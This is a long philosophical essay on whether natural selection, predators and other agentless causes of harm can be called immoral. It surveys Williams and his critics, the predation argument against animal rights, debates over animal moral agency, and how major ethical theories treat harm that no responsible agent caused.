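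The comparison is easy for a single killing, where the alternative is the same group of langurs with the infant alive. It is much harder for natural selection as a whole, and here Cobb has a point. Natural selection needs so few conditions that a world without it might be a world without life, or one in which a god makes every animal by hand. Stephen made a similar point in 1893 when he said that we may call the actual system good or bad depending on whether we imagine a worse or a better one in its place. Williams drew a conclusion about the entire process from evidence about particular harms.

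The comparison has a further problem, which Cobb did not raise. A war consists of things that people do. Even if no one is to blame for starting it, ministers and soldiers make choices every day it lasts, and those choices may be why "immoral" seems the right word. Ant colonies also fight, and thousands of ants may die. If ants can feel pain, the battle may be very bad, but pacifists do not usually call it immoral.

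Williams wanted to say that physical nature is merely indifferent and that living nature is worse. His definition of "immoral" doesn't separate the two, because it covers anything that systematically produces repugnant results. A geological fault that destroys a city every few centuries produces such results with some regularity, so by that definition it is immoral too. The comparison with war cannot support the distinction either, so Williams needed another argument.

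### Is selfishness good, or a matter of viewpoint?

Ralph Wendell Burhoe, the founding editor of *Zygon*, agreed with Williams about genes but found the facts encouraging. In *On "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective" by George C. Williams*, Burhoe (1988) argued that anything that lasts, from an atom to a society, must maintain its own pattern. Genes that did not preserve and copy themselves would lose information that took a very long time to accumulate, so their "selfishness" is "both necessary and good". Burhoe also believed that nature tends to build more complex stable patterns on top of simpler ones. In his view, human culture and human genes live in partnership, like a termite and the bacteria in its gut, and this partnership allows people to cooperate with strangers. He concluded that we do not need to fight nature, which made us and will select whatever comes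 next.

Self-copying may be necessary for life, and life may be good, but it does not follow that everything that copies itself is good, or that the langur's infanticide is. The smallpox virus also copied itself very successfully. Williams answered that evolution is encouraging only if it is heading in the right direction, and he saw no reason to believe it usually is. He was no more hopeful about culture, since the habit of smoking spread faster than many sound public health practices and killed people just as bacterial infections do.

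Hrdy was the only one of the four who did not suggest that evolution is good on the whole. In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, Hrdy (1988) questioned the moral vocabulary. She described how a male baboon may attack a female for no obvious reason. The primatologist Barbara Smuts realised that in some cases the female had earlier challenged another female with which the male had a close bond. He is vindictive and dangerous from the victim's point of view but loyal from his companion's. Similarly, a female that mates with a second male may seem to betray the first, but she may also be making the second less likely to kill her infant, so one could call the same act adultery or maternal devotion.

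Hrdy concluded that it would be hard to construct a morality that was neutral between species. People admire those who nurture children, and they don't much care about tadpoles, because people are the ones making the judgment. Her examples are a reason to avoid words like "betrayal", which describe an event from one animal's standpoint, but they are a weaker reason to avoid "bad". A bite wound hurts just as much whether we describe it from the standpoint of the victim, the attacker or the attacker's companion, and anyone who adds up harms can include all three animals.

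Williams defended the use of accusing words for animals. He complained that biologists object to "rape" and "slavery" because these are human practices that depend on culture, yet nobody objects to "courtship", which depends on culture just as much. Some biologists even left out the facts. One treatise on Antarctic penguins mentioned gangs of "hooligans" that killed stray chicks, but a description of their crimes was left out on purpose. Williams was right that a biologist should report such things. But "slavery" differs from "courtship" because calling a man a slave-owner already accuses him. Someone who applies the word to ants must either drop the accusation or explain how an ant could deserve it.

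### Fangs and lightning

Williams used design to separate living from physical nature. He saw "a morally important difference" between a lightning strike and a rattlesnake's bite, because the snake has weapons "precisely designed and used to produce a victim". He thought anyone who missed this must be intellectually dead. He granted that a snake's mind is very different from a morally accountable human being's, but said he would rather discuss how the snake differs from lightning.

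In *Response to Williams*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (1988) disagreed, arguing that if the snake strikes blindly, "there really is no moral difference between it and the lightning". He asked why courts would otherwise find some defendants not guilty because of mental incompetence. For Ruse, morality requires a conscious being that makes judgments and intends some consequences and not others. People are such beings, chimpanzees probably are, and snakes probably aren't. Ruse also thought that Williams had taken metaphors literally, since nobody designed the fangs and they are only figuratively weapons. His other objections, about the origin of the moral sense and deriving values from facts, concern the foundations of ethics more than the snake.

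Williams (1988), in *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, denied that "functional design" was a metaphor. An engineer building a device to inject poison could list what it would need, and the snake's equipment matches that list in great detail. Williams meant only this match by "functional design". The term doesn't imply whether the designer was a divine engineer, natural selection, or anything else capable of the job.

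Williams is right about the word "design". Snakes have fangs today because of what fangs did for earlier snakes, so a fang is for injecting venom in a sense in which lightning is not for anything. But his reply doesn't answer Ruse's main objection. Ruse could drop the complaint about metaphor and still ask why design should matter morally if neither the snake nor the process that shaped it understands anything.

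A landmine shows why people expect design to matter morally. Suppose one woman steps on a mine and another falls into a sinkhole, and they suffer the same injuries. Only the first is the victim of a crime, because someone laid the mine to maim whoever came along. The mine's mechanism is evidence of that intention. With human weapons, design and intention nearly always go together, so we learn to infer one from the other. A snake's fang is at least as intricate as the mine, but it arose only because some snakes caught more prey than others. When Williams says that design implies nothing about the designer, he gives up the link to intention that makes a weapon's design morally important.

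Design does make a practical difference. Harm from an adaptation is likely to recur, because the adaptation is inherited, and it is usually more reliable than harm from an accident. It is also harder to prevent. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, whereas lightning does not change when people put up lightning rods. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about harmful adaptations, because we should expect more harm from them, but design does not make any single death worse.

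The third difference is that a rattlesnake gets a meal when it kills a mouse, whereas usually nothing gains much when lightning kills one. If the two mice suffer equally and the snake can enjoy anything at all, the death by snakebite is slightly less bad overall. Most venom is an adaptation for subduing prey, and the pain is a side effect. A honeybee's sting is an exception, since it deters attackers partly because it hurts. Even so, the bee's victim is no worse off than someone in equal pain from a thorn that has no such function.

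Organs for killing don't seem to make a world worse if the amount of death and suffering stays the same. If the same number of animals died each year on two islands, in the same amount of pain, but from rockfalls on one and snakebite on the other, many people would find the island with the snakes more sinister. But if they had to send a herd of goats to one of the islands, and knew that the risks and suffering would always be equal, it is hard to see what reason they could give for choosing the rocks. Their reaction to the snakes probably comes from experience with human enemies, who do become more dangerous when they have weapons and mean to use them.

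### What is left of the charge

Without the appeal to design, Williams's "immoral" means that natural selection regularly produces very bad results. That claim is well supported for particular results such as infanticide, and Hamilton's rule helps to explain why they keep appearing. But the claim is only about how bad the results are. Williams said from the start that he was not alleging intention or accountability, and he gave no independent argument that natural selection breaks a moral requirement. He therefore disagreed with Huxley less than it seems. He thought the results were worse than Huxley did and wanted a stronger word for them.

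"Indifferent" is also accurate as a description of how natural selection works. As with the wasp's feeding habits, only a trait's effect on reproduction matters, so the hurt it causes counts neither for nor against it, and the same is true of kindness. The langur's attack on an infant and the aunt's defence of that infant both evolved in this way. The two answers are compatible, because natural selection is as indifferent to suffering as a falling rock and many of its results are terrible.

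Williams called natural selection an enemy, as Huxley had, but also "abysmally stupid" and a "mindless fool". This stupidity gave him hope, because a process without foresight can produce abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and striking bargains but end up serving strangers. For example, one person can persuade another to give blood anonymously, which does nothing to spread the donor's genes. He also thought that people should distrust moral attitudes that grow out of family life and group loyalty, since those attitudes evolved by helping genes to spread.

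Cobb thought this was the wrong way to use the biology. He argued that setting justice against family feeling would fail, and would destroy the fabric of society if it succeeded. He preferred to extend the feeling until people regard the wider community as a family of families. He did not expect this to be easy, because people cling to the division between "us" and "them", and he called for an unremitting effort to overcome it. Williams replied that this effort was "surely the struggle proposed by Thomas Huxley", and that he agreed with it.

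## Does a predator do wrong when it kills?

A wolf is a better candidate for wrongdoing than natural selection because, in some sense, it kills on purpose. It sees the sheep, wants it, and changes direction when the sheep turns. Yet few people think the wolf does anything wrong, and philosophers took up the question mainly because of a dispute about whether animals have rights.

The campaigner Henry Salt argued in 1892 that animals have rights. In 1903 the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie asked whether Salt's supporters would have to execute blackbirds for eating worms and keep the cat in at night to stop her wickedly killing a mouse. Ritchie thought that anyone who took animal rights seriously would have to say yes, and he considered this a good reason to reject the idea.

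### The predation argument

Philosophers call this the predation argument. It is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it:

1. If animals have moral rights, predators violate the rights of their prey.
2. If predators violate rights, people have a duty to stop them, and so to police nature.
3. It is absurd to suppose that people have a duty to police nature.
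4. Therefore, animals do not have moral rights.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of animal rights has to reject at least one of them.

Another version does not mention rights. Sözmen (2013), in *Harm in the Wild*, quotes it from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Steve Sapontzis, who rejected it. If people ought to relieve avoidable animal suffering, then they ought to prevent predation, because prey animals suffer. An obligation to prevent predation is absurd, so people have no obligation to relieve avoidable animal suffering. Sözmen points out that the argument works just as well with famine, disease and natural disasters in place of predation. Nobody thinks that a drought violates a gazelle's rights, so this version does not depend on the predator doing anything wrong.

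People also appeal to predators to defend eating meat. *The Predation Argument* (Fink, 2005) quotes a writer who argues that if predators may kill for food, humans may too. But "it is acceptable for a wolf to kill" can mean either that the wolf has permission or that permission and prohibition don't apply to wolves, just as they don't apply to a river that floods a road. People could claim the same permission as the wolf only if it had one. Most people who say that the wolf does nothing wrong probably mean that moral rules don't apply to it.

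### Regan's answer

The philosopher Tom Regan gave the standard reply to the rights version in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that only moral agents can have duties, because only they can use impartial reasons to decide what to do. A wolf cannot do this, so it has no duty to respect the sheep's rights. In the passage that Fink quotes, Regan concludes that we have no duty to defend the sheep, because the wolf "neither can nor does violate anyone's rights".

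This is a good reason to reject the first premise, but it does not show that we may leave the sheep to the wolf. If a four-year-old found a loaded gun and aimed it at a baby, we would take the gun away, even though the child is barely a moral agent. *Is There a Moral Problem in Predation?* (Allegri, 2022) quotes a similar objection from the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott. He pointed out that society locks up the criminally insane to protect others, though courts do not punish them, and asked why Regan should not also want predators humanely confined in zoos. Sözmen adds that if only moral agents could create a duty to rescue, we would have to save a child from a murderous adult but not from a tiger.

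In 1990 the philosopher Dale Jamieson tested Regan's view with a boulder that will crush a man unless someone warns him. In some versions a woman sets it rolling, on purpose or by accident, and in others a wolf or a landslide does. We seem to have the same duty to warn him in every version, yet neither a wolf nor a landslide can violate his rights. Regan replied that he had never meant to say that we have duties only to victims of injustice. He said we may also have a general duty to help those in need, called beneficence, and admitted that he should have said more about it. But that duty does not depend on what causes the danger, so if it requires us to help the man, it may also require us to help the sheep.

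Regan therefore needed another reason for not protecting the sheep. He argued that wild animals, unlike young children, generally have the abilities they need to survive without us. According to Allegri, the philosopher Jeff McMahan answered that in some species only about 1 per cent of the young reach adulthood, so they are not very competent at surviving. A newborn fawn is as helpless against a wolf as a child is against a tiger. And no one would refuse to save an experienced hunter from a bear out of respect for the hunter's abilities.

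A defender of Regan can still say that a predator's kill involves a wrong when a person brings it about. The philosopher Josh Milburn argues in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem* that strong animal rights need not require people to protect prey. He compares a wolf that kills a deer in remote woodland with a zoo wolf that kills a deer a keeper has put in its enclosure. The keeper is to blame for the zoo deer's death. The wolf does the same thing in both cases and the deer may suffer just as much, but only the zoo deer was wronged by a moral agent.

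These cases show that a duty to prevent harm does not require a wrongdoer. We would also warn the man about a landslide, so the cases do not show that the wolf does wrong. Regan can therefore be right that the wolf does no wrong and still be wrong to infer that we owe the sheep no help.

### Can a killing be wrong if nobody is to blame?

Stephen Sapontzis thought that a predator's act could be wrong even though the predator was not responsible for it. In a passage that Fink quotes, he described a child who torments a cat and is too young to understand moral obligations. We may not hold the child responsible, but we do not conclude that nothing is wrong with tormenting the cat. Sapontzis said the same about a criminally insane person's acts. Fink concludes that a cat that torments a bird does wrong too, and that a wolf's attack on a sheep is not morally neutral just because the wolf doesn't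 know any better.

The phrase "something wrong with" makes this argument look stronger than it is. If a gate blows shut on the cat's tail, there is something wrong with what is happening, and anyone nearby should open the gate, but the gate has not acted wrongly. Unlike the gate, the child wants to do what she does. She also differs from the wolf, because telling her "that's wrong" helps her come to understand it. Delon (2024) similarly argues in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that people judge children's motives partly to bring them into the moral community. This reason does not apply to a wolf.

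It does not apply to the insane killer either, since nobody is trying to educate him. We might call his act wrong because it would be wrong for a sane person to do the same in the same circumstances. But to apply this test to the wolf, we have to imagine a sane being that must kill sheep or starve. Fink allows that hunting might be acceptable for traditional Inuit, who had no other food. By that standard, the wolf's act may not be wrong, but a well-fed cat's treatment of a bird would be.

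Need does not justify everything. A man who could survive only by taking organs from one victim after another would not be allowed to do it. Whether the imagined being may kill sheep depends on how much a sheep's life counts against its own, and on how many sheep it needs. So even if an animal that understands nothing can act wrongly, it doesn't follow that predation is wrong.

On some theories of wrongness, moral requirements can apply to beings that cannot understand them. But we do not have to accept this to explain the cases Sapontzis described. If the cat's suffering is bad, that is reason enough to stop the child. Likewise, if the bird's suffering is bad, that is reason enough to stop the cat, whether or not the cat broke a rule.

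Critics of Regan sometimes confuse judging an act wrong with judging a harm bad. Allegri quotes one of them, Torres, who says that moral agency matters for responsibility and punishment but not for the "rightness or wrongness of the harm itself". But rightness and wrongness apply to acts, and a harm is only more or less bad. Torres is more convincing in saying that nobody in the debate thinks animals have duties, and that the question is whether people have a duty to stop animals from harming one another.

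Lewis Gompertz, an early campaigner for animals, had raised much of this in 1824 in *Moral Inquiries on the Situation of Man and of Brutes*. In a dialogue, he questioned whether we should judge animals that kill each other differently from people who do similar things. He said he would try to stop any animal he saw trying to kill another, although he might be wrong to do so. He did not think the extinction of carnivores would necessarily be bad, and supposed that wolves might be able to live on plants. Gompertz could want to stop the killing without deciding that the killer was guilty. The American zoologist J. Howard Moore was less careful, calling carnivores "relentless brutes" in 1895 and describing them as criminal races in 1907.

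### A reason to prevent predation

McMahan's argument in *The Moral Problem of Predation* depends only on predation being bad for the prey. Suffering is bad for whoever feels it, so any moral agent who can prevent it has a reason to do so, though perhaps not a decisive one. McMahan quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's remark that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a human does. Death is bad as well as pain, because it deprives the gazelle of good experiences it might have had. McMahan therefore rejects the suggestion that making predation less painful would be enough.

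He also describes an online video in which a herd of adult water buffalo drives off lions that are about to kill a calf. Viewers feel relieved, he says, although they know that the lions are neither immoral nor cruel and may now go hungry. Their relief is about what happens to the calf, and they can feel it without resenting the lions.

McMahan distinguishes a reason from an obligation. Someone may have a strong reason to prevent predation but stronger reasons not to try. He also thinks that our reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than our reason to prevent it. The reason not to buy factory-farmed meat is therefore stronger than the reason to stop wolves from causing the same amount of suffering.

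Given these distinctions, the duty to prevent predation looks less absurd. People already rescue individual animals from drowning, starvation and injury, and nobody considers that ridiculous. Sözmen suggests that those who find a duty to prevent predation ridiculous are picturing people diving into the sea to stop big fish from eating little ones. Sapontzis held that we should prevent predation only where doing so would cause less suffering than it prevented. In practice, that may mean keeping the cat in at night, which many cat owners already do, though Ritchie thought the idea ridiculous.

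McMahan accepts that almost any attempt to reduce predation now would probably backfire, which he calls the Counterproductivity Objection. Without predators, herbivores could multiply until they ran out of food, and more of them would die slowly of hunger and disease. But he thinks ecologists may eventually learn how to avoid this problem, and recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. This objection, too, is about results. If it is right, we should leave wolves alone because deer would suffer more without them, not because wolves are innocent.

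The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston doubts that predation is bad on balance. According to Allegri, he argues that predation transfers value rather than destroying it, because the moose's loss is the wolf's gain. Whether the gain is large enough depends on the numbers. Suppose that a predator gains G units of well-being from eating k prey over its life. The average loss to each of them is

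L = W + S − A

where W is the well-being the animal would have had if it had lived on, S is the suffering of being caught and killed, and A is the suffering of the death it would have died instead. The prey lose more in total than the predator gains if kL > G. If a lynx's whole life is worth 50 units and it eats 200 hares, the hares lose more whenever L is above a quarter of a unit.

But L can also be negative. A deer that would otherwise have starved over the next month has only misery ahead of it, so W is below zero, and starving may hurt more than a quick kill. Since every animal dies of something, we cannot count all of S as harm caused by predation. The formula also leaves out how predators affect the number of animals born. This makes it harder to judge whether a calf's species would be better off without lions than to judge that a healthy calf's death is bad.

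Someone can think predation is bad and still deny that we have a duty to end it. The philosopher Ty Raterman describes people who see predation, like gravity, as neither good nor bad, and others who are thrilled to watch a lion bring down a wildebeest. He thinks we should lament predation, but that lamenting it does not oblige us to intervene.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2003), in *Policing Nature*, goes further and proposes that governments stop subsidising the spread of carnivores, relax restrictions on hunting them, and be readier to use them than other animals in laboratory experiments. The reason for experimenting on a fox rather than a rabbit is that removing the fox saves rabbits, though the choice looks like a punishment. This reason would not apply to a fox that ate only carrion.

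Recent work mostly concerns the conflict between the welfare of individual animals and the protection of wild places. Hampton, Newsome and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving predation*, point to evidence that wildlife managers have been giving veterinary treatment to animals injured by predators, and see a conflict between the health of those animals and the wildness of the ecosystem. Treating an injured animal does not require judging that the predator did wrong. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, note that conservationists have historically cared more about species and natural processes than about individual animals. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) tries to reconcile a duty to reduce such suffering with the fear that intervention will do harm, and recommends a precautionary approach.

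### Do some animals act for moral reasons?

Regan assumed that wolves do not act for moral reasons. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argued that some animals do, but that they are still not responsible for their actions. He called them moral subjects. Pierce explains in a review of the book that Rowlands considers every moral agent a moral subject, but that a moral subject need not be a moral agent.

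The evidence includes incidents in which animals helped others or tried to. Delon describes a dog in Chile that wove through highway traffic to drag another dog out of the road after a vehicle had knocked it unconscious. In Uganda, dominant male chimpanzees helped females and young ones across a busy road. An elephant named Grace tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and seemed distressed when she failed. Monsó and Andrews, in *Animal Moral Psychologies*, add a family cat in California that chased away a dog that had pulled a four-year-old boy off his bike.

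These are anecdotes, although Delon says they illustrate a growing body of evidence from laboratory and field studies. The animals' motives are also unclear, since the cat may have been defending its territory. Pierce notes that Rowlands uses the scientific evidence mainly to show that the question is serious, because he thinks the difficulty is in interpreting the evidence, not in collecting more.

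Rowlands argues that an animal without moral concepts can still have a moral motive, because an emotion can track a moral truth. In Delon's account, an emotion has moral content if some moral claim must be true whenever the emotion is not misguided. If the Chilean dog was right to be distressed at the sight of its companion, then the companion's plight was bad, even if the dog did not think "this is bad". Similarly, a mouse's fear of a snake is appropriate only if the snake is dangerous, though the mouse may have no concept of danger.

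For Rowlands, a moral agent, meaning one that can be held responsible, must also understand what it is doing, foresee the likely consequences and be able to evaluate them. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he said that holding animals responsible "doesn't really make sense" and recalled the medieval courts that tried and executed animals.

Some critics doubt that moral subjects act for moral reasons at all. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, argues that they only respond to such reasons. A man who turns off a fire alarm because the noise annoys him is responding to a sign of danger, but he isn't acting because of the danger. Similarly, the dog may have found its companion's state unpleasant and acted to end that feeling. Ring still thinks animals can be morally responsible, and that Rowlands denies this because he sets the requirements too high. Tom Sorell, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*,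 is more sceptical and holds that moral behaviour requires acting for certain kinds of reason. Rowlands accepts this requirement in his reply, but thinks some animals meet it.

Delon argues that Rowlands cannot separate moral motives from responsibility so sharply. On one prominent theory, Quality of Will, people are responsible for an act if it expresses goodwill, ill will or indifference. Goodwill means caring about the things that make an act right, even without recognising that they do. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but he deserves praise because he is moved by the fact that Jim is a person and a friend. If Grace was moved by the matriarch's distress in the same way, she seems to deserve praise too, and an elephant that walked past might deserve blame. If she was not, saying that she acted for a moral reason means much less than it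 appears to. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than Rowlands believes.

Rowlands had tried to separate immoral motives from responsibility using a 1993 murder case, in which two ten-year-old English boys abducted and killed a much younger child, James Bulger. He expects us to agree that their motives were evil although they were too young to be responsible. Delon answers that a court did convict them, and that if they were not responsible, their motives may have been pathological rather than immoral. The case is too disputed to settle the matter. Delon also acknowledges that the dilemma depends on Quality of Will, so someone with a more demanding theory of responsibility can avoid it.

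Even if Rowlands is right, his theory gives little reason to think predation is wrong. The best evidence of moral motives in animals concerns how they treat companions. A wolf hunts a sheep because it is hungry, and if it notices the sheep's fear at all, it may take it only as a sign that the hunt is going well. Orcas that torment baby seals and chimpanzees that kill infant chimpanzees are better candidates for cruelty. Asia Ferrin and Dorna Behdadi, two philosophers Delon discusses, think that some animals may be accountable to members of their own group, with whom they share norms. On this view, a wolf may be accountable to other wolves but not to sheep, because it shares no norms with sheep.

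Calling predators immoral could also do harm. Delon cites experiments in which people gave less moral standing to animals they saw as harmful, however intelligent or sentient the animals were. Farmers who already regard wolves as a nuisance might treat them worse if they also thought them wicked. This risk is a reason to demand good evidence before we call wolves immoral, though it doesn't show whether they are.

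The boundary of moral agency may not be sharp. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against the view that moral agency begins at a threshold. If it comes in degrees, an unusually sensitive animal might have a little of it, and a correspondingly small degree of responsibility. This would matter more for a chimpanzee that attacks a companion than for a spider that eats a fly.

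### Natural, normal and necessary

On Regan's account, predators are permitted to kill only because they cannot understand morality. Bruers (2015), in *The Predation and Procreation Problems*, thinks this explanation cannot be right. Bruers's intuition is that dolphins would still be allowed to eat fish if they became slightly more intelligent and developed a full morality.

Bruers therefore proposes a principle that does not mention moral agency. It always allows a harmful behaviour that is natural, normal and necessary. A behaviour is natural if it arose through blind evolution rather than conscious invention, normal if it is common, and necessary if individuals and populations need it to survive. Predation meets all three conditions. So does reproduction in species whose young mostly die early, and so does walking, even if it crushes insects that can feel.

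The principle rests on the value of biodiversity, which Bruers defines as the variety that results directly from natural evolution. If every predator stopped hunting, much of that variety would disappear, and Bruers thinks this loss could be worse than the suffering predators cause. Stopping one wolf would not affect biodiversity, but Bruers argues that a duty to stop one wolf would have to be a duty to stop all predators in similar situations.

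Each condition gives odd results:

- **Normality.** Bruers accepts that if a few animals evolved a new and harmful way of feeding, they would not be allowed to use it, even if they needed it to survive. Their descendants could, once there were enough of them. But by then the behaviour would be doing far more harm.
- **Naturalness.** Bruers says that killing animals with cars is wrong because cars are not natural. By the same reasoning, an Arctic hunter with no other food could not use a harpoon, which is also an invention.
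- **Necessity.** A male langur that kills an infant after taking over a group does not need to do so to survive. Bruers rules out harmful behaviours that fail any of the conditions, so the principle seems to condemn a monkey that could never follow it.

If fish are the dolphins' only possible food, necessity alone may justify eating them, as Fink suggests it may for the Inuit. If the dolphins understood what fish suffer and were offered a seaweed diet on which they could live just as well, their position would be much like that of people who eat meat without needing it. It would then no longer be obvious that they may go on eating fish, even though hunting would be as natural and normal for them as before.

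Paez (2015) replies in *Intuitions Gone Astray* that Bruers gives biodiversity too much weight. Paez imagines a drought in which the last predators in a region are close to starving when a weak and unprepared human tribe arrives, fleeing a famine. The predators will very probably kill the whole tribe, but we could easily alter them genetically so that they live on plants. Hardly anyone would let the tribe die to preserve a natural pattern of behaviour. Bruers agrees that species membership is morally arbitrary, so Paez concludes that we should also alter the predators to save a herd of herbivores. One could reply that people lose more by dying than deer do. That would weaken the case for saving the herd, but it would not show that biodiversity matters more than the lives of the deer.

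Paez also assumes that most wild animals have lives that are bad on balance, which nobody has established. The example of the tribe does not depend on that assumption and is the stronger part of the reply.

Bruers had conceded much of this in a footnote, which says that people will have a duty to intervene once there are feasible alternatives, such as healthy vegan food for predators. Nearly a decade later, Bruers and co-authors (2024) argued in *Nature without suffering* that biotechnology could make it feasible to turn predators into herbivores. So a predator may be allowed to kill even if people have a duty to make the killing unnecessary. Similarly, a starving man who takes a loaf of bread may do nothing wrong, even if his neighbours should have fed him.

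## Which theories of ethics can condemn harm that no responsible agent caused?

Suppose a new strain of bacteria gets into a city's water supply and kills a thousand people within a week. The engineers followed every rule, and nobody could have stopped it in time. In another city, a man poisons the reservoir and a thousand people die just as painfully. Most people would call both events terrible but only the poisoning immoral. Natural selection seems to be like the bacteria, because it cannot understand or follow a moral requirement. But some moral theories apply to much more than people and their actions.

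### Acts, motives and climates

Consequentialists judge things by how good or bad their results are. The best-known version of their theory is act consequentialism, which *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (Ord 2008) defines as the view that an act is right if it would lead to a better outcome than any available alternative. Suppose a health officer does learn of the bacteria in time. Twenty people will die if she shuts off the water, 100 if she tells everyone to boil it, and 1,000 if she waits. If nothing else is at stake, only shutting off the water is right. Telling people to boil it is wrong, even though 900 fewer people would die than if she waited.

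An act consequentialist ranks outcomes before judging anyone, and so can say that a thousand deaths are bad whatever caused them. Bacteria do nothing right or wrong, because they do not choose between alternatives, but people who could have helped and didn't may have acted wrongly. If the officer could have saved everyone without sacrificing anything and chose to wait, the outcome of her choice was as bad as the outcome of the poisoner's.

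It may be too strong to call every act short of the best "wrong". McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, considers someone who gives perhaps a third of his spare income and three evenings a week to helping the poor. He could do more, so act consequentialism implies that he acts wrongly, yet it seems absurd to blame him. McElwee concludes that the theory is more plausible as an account of what we have most reason to do than of what we are obliged to do.

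Motives, laws and habits also have results, some of which do not come about through acts. For example, the philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pointed out that two people who know they care about each other feel reassured before either has done anything. They saw no good reason to judge only acts directly by their results, and called the view that we should judge everything this way "global consequentialism". Ord quotes Derek Parfit extending consequentialism to the climate and the colour of our eyes, and Shelly Kagan extending it to "atoms, the weather, sewer systems, suns".

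One attraction of global consequentialism is that it can judge an act and its motive differently. In an example McElwee takes from the philosopher Julia Driver, a compassionate woman has the chance to kill an evil dictator but cannot bring herself to strangle him with a shoelace. A global consequentialist can say that she did the wrong thing but that compassion is the right motive for her to have, because it usually leads to better results than ruthlessness would.

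Global consequentialists disagree about which moral terms apply to things other than acts. Pettit and Smith call the best of anything "right", whether it is an act, a motive or a set of rules. Parfit writes of the best possible climate but keeps "ought" for what people do, and Ord thinks Kagan does much the same. Parfit's version lets us call natural selection bad, in the sense that it is worse than some alternative, but we need Pettit and Smith's version to call it wrong.

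Even on that version, the charge is hard to support. Ord points out that a climate can be best only in some role, such as being the climate of Oxford in the eighteenth century. On Ord's definition, something is right in a role if it can fill that role and would be better in it than anything else of its kind that can. So natural selection is the wrong process for shaping life on Earth only if some other process could have done it with better results. We can still say that an impossible process would have been better, just as we can ask whether it would be better to fly or to be invisible. But no superpower is the right one for a person to have, because nobody can have any. Cobb's complaint that Williams never named an alternative to natural selection is therefore a good objection to calling it wrong, but not to calling it worse than something we can imagine.

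The best option of its kind can still be worse than having none. Suppose that, of all the people Maxwell could kill, killing Helen would do the least harm. On Pettit and Smith's definition, Helen is the right person for Maxwell to kill. But Ord observes that Maxwell still ought not to kill her, because it would be better to kill nobody. Similarly, natural selection might be the best process that could have shaped living things, simply because it was the only one, and it might still have been better if the planet had stayed lifeless. Whether a lifeless planet would have been better depends on the balance of suffering and well-being in nature, which nobody knows.

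We could also treat acts and climates alike by no longer calling anything wrong. Scalar consequentialists, such as Alastair Norcross, only rank things as better or worse. On a global version of their view, we would judge the poisoner and the bacteria in the same terms, but we could no longer say that the poisoner did something impermissible.

Other consequentialists do not extend the theory to climates. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, applies it only to types of thing that can appropriately be called "right" or "wrong", and suggests that this is roughly what most consequentialists have had in mind. Greaves's examples are acts, decision procedures, character traits, motives and public moral codes, all of which people have or adopt. Driver finds talk of the right climate odd, because "moral agents are sensitive to reasons; climates are not". McElwee suggests that we can make sense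 of it if the right climate is the one it would be right to choose if we had to choose between climates, which turns it into a judgement about an act.

In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) has since separated two senses of "ought". In the weak sense, an agent ought to take whichever option has the best expected results. In the strong sense, the option must also be obligatory, which requires that taking it not be so burdensome that we would be unwilling to blame the agent for refusing. We might stretch the weak sense to cover a process, but the strong sense cannot apply because a process has no options and there is nobody to blame.

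### A will, a demand and a character

Immanuel Kant began the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Without a good will, courage and a cool head can make a scoundrel more dangerous. Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is a duty. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices just to keep his customers does what duty requires, but his honesty has no moral worth.

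In *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, C. D. Broad (1930) reads Kant as making even the rightness of an act depend on its motive. On this reading, an act is right only if recognising that a right principle requires it would have been enough to make the agent do it. A principle is right only if every rational being could consistently will that everyone should act on it. Many readers of Kant would say that the test of motive concerns an act's moral worth, and that a shopkeeper who is honest only for profit still acts rightly. On either reading, the theory applies only to beings that can act on principles. Someone who poisons a reservoir can hardly will that everyone should do so when it suits them, because he needs to drink the water too. Bacteria that contaminate a reservoir don't act on principles, so the test does not apply to them.

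In Kant's terms, an epidemic is a great ill but not an evil. German has separate words for the two, *Übel* for an ill such as gout and *Böse* for the evil of a will or an act. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant discussed a Stoic who cried out during an attack of gout that he would never admit that pain was evil. Kant thought the Stoic was right, even if people might laugh at him.

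T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases wrongness on what people can justify to one another. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that allowed it. Anyone who drinks water could reject a principle that allowed people to poison it. Rejecting a principle that allowed bacteria to multiply would be pointless, because bacteria do not govern themselves by principles. But people could also reject a principle that let a health officer ignore an epidemic she could easily stop, so contractualism can condemn her for doing nothing.

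Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) treats an obligation as a demand that others have the authority to make. Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that your pain is bad, which is a reason for him, or anyone else who can, to get his foot off yours. Or you could demand that he move. That demand is addressed to him in particular, and it gives him a reason to move because you are entitled to make it. If a rock is lying on your foot, your pain still gives people a reason to lift it off, but there is no point in demanding that the rock move.

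Virtue ethics starts from character. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that neither an animal nor a god has virtue or vice. A vice is a settled way of wanting, feeling and choosing badly. McElwee similarly describes virtue as a correct response to what is valuable, which includes being glad when others are happy and pained when they suffer. The poisoner responds appallingly to other people's lives, but bacteria do not respond to them at all, so it would be a mistake to call bacteria callous.

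McElwee has a good counterexample to the global consequentialist reply that a vice is simply a trait with bad results. Suppose a powerful demon makes malice always do good. We would then have a reason to encourage malice, but wishing suffering on others would still not be a virtue, because it would not be admirable. If good results cannot make malice a virtue, it is hard to see why bad results alone should make something vicious.

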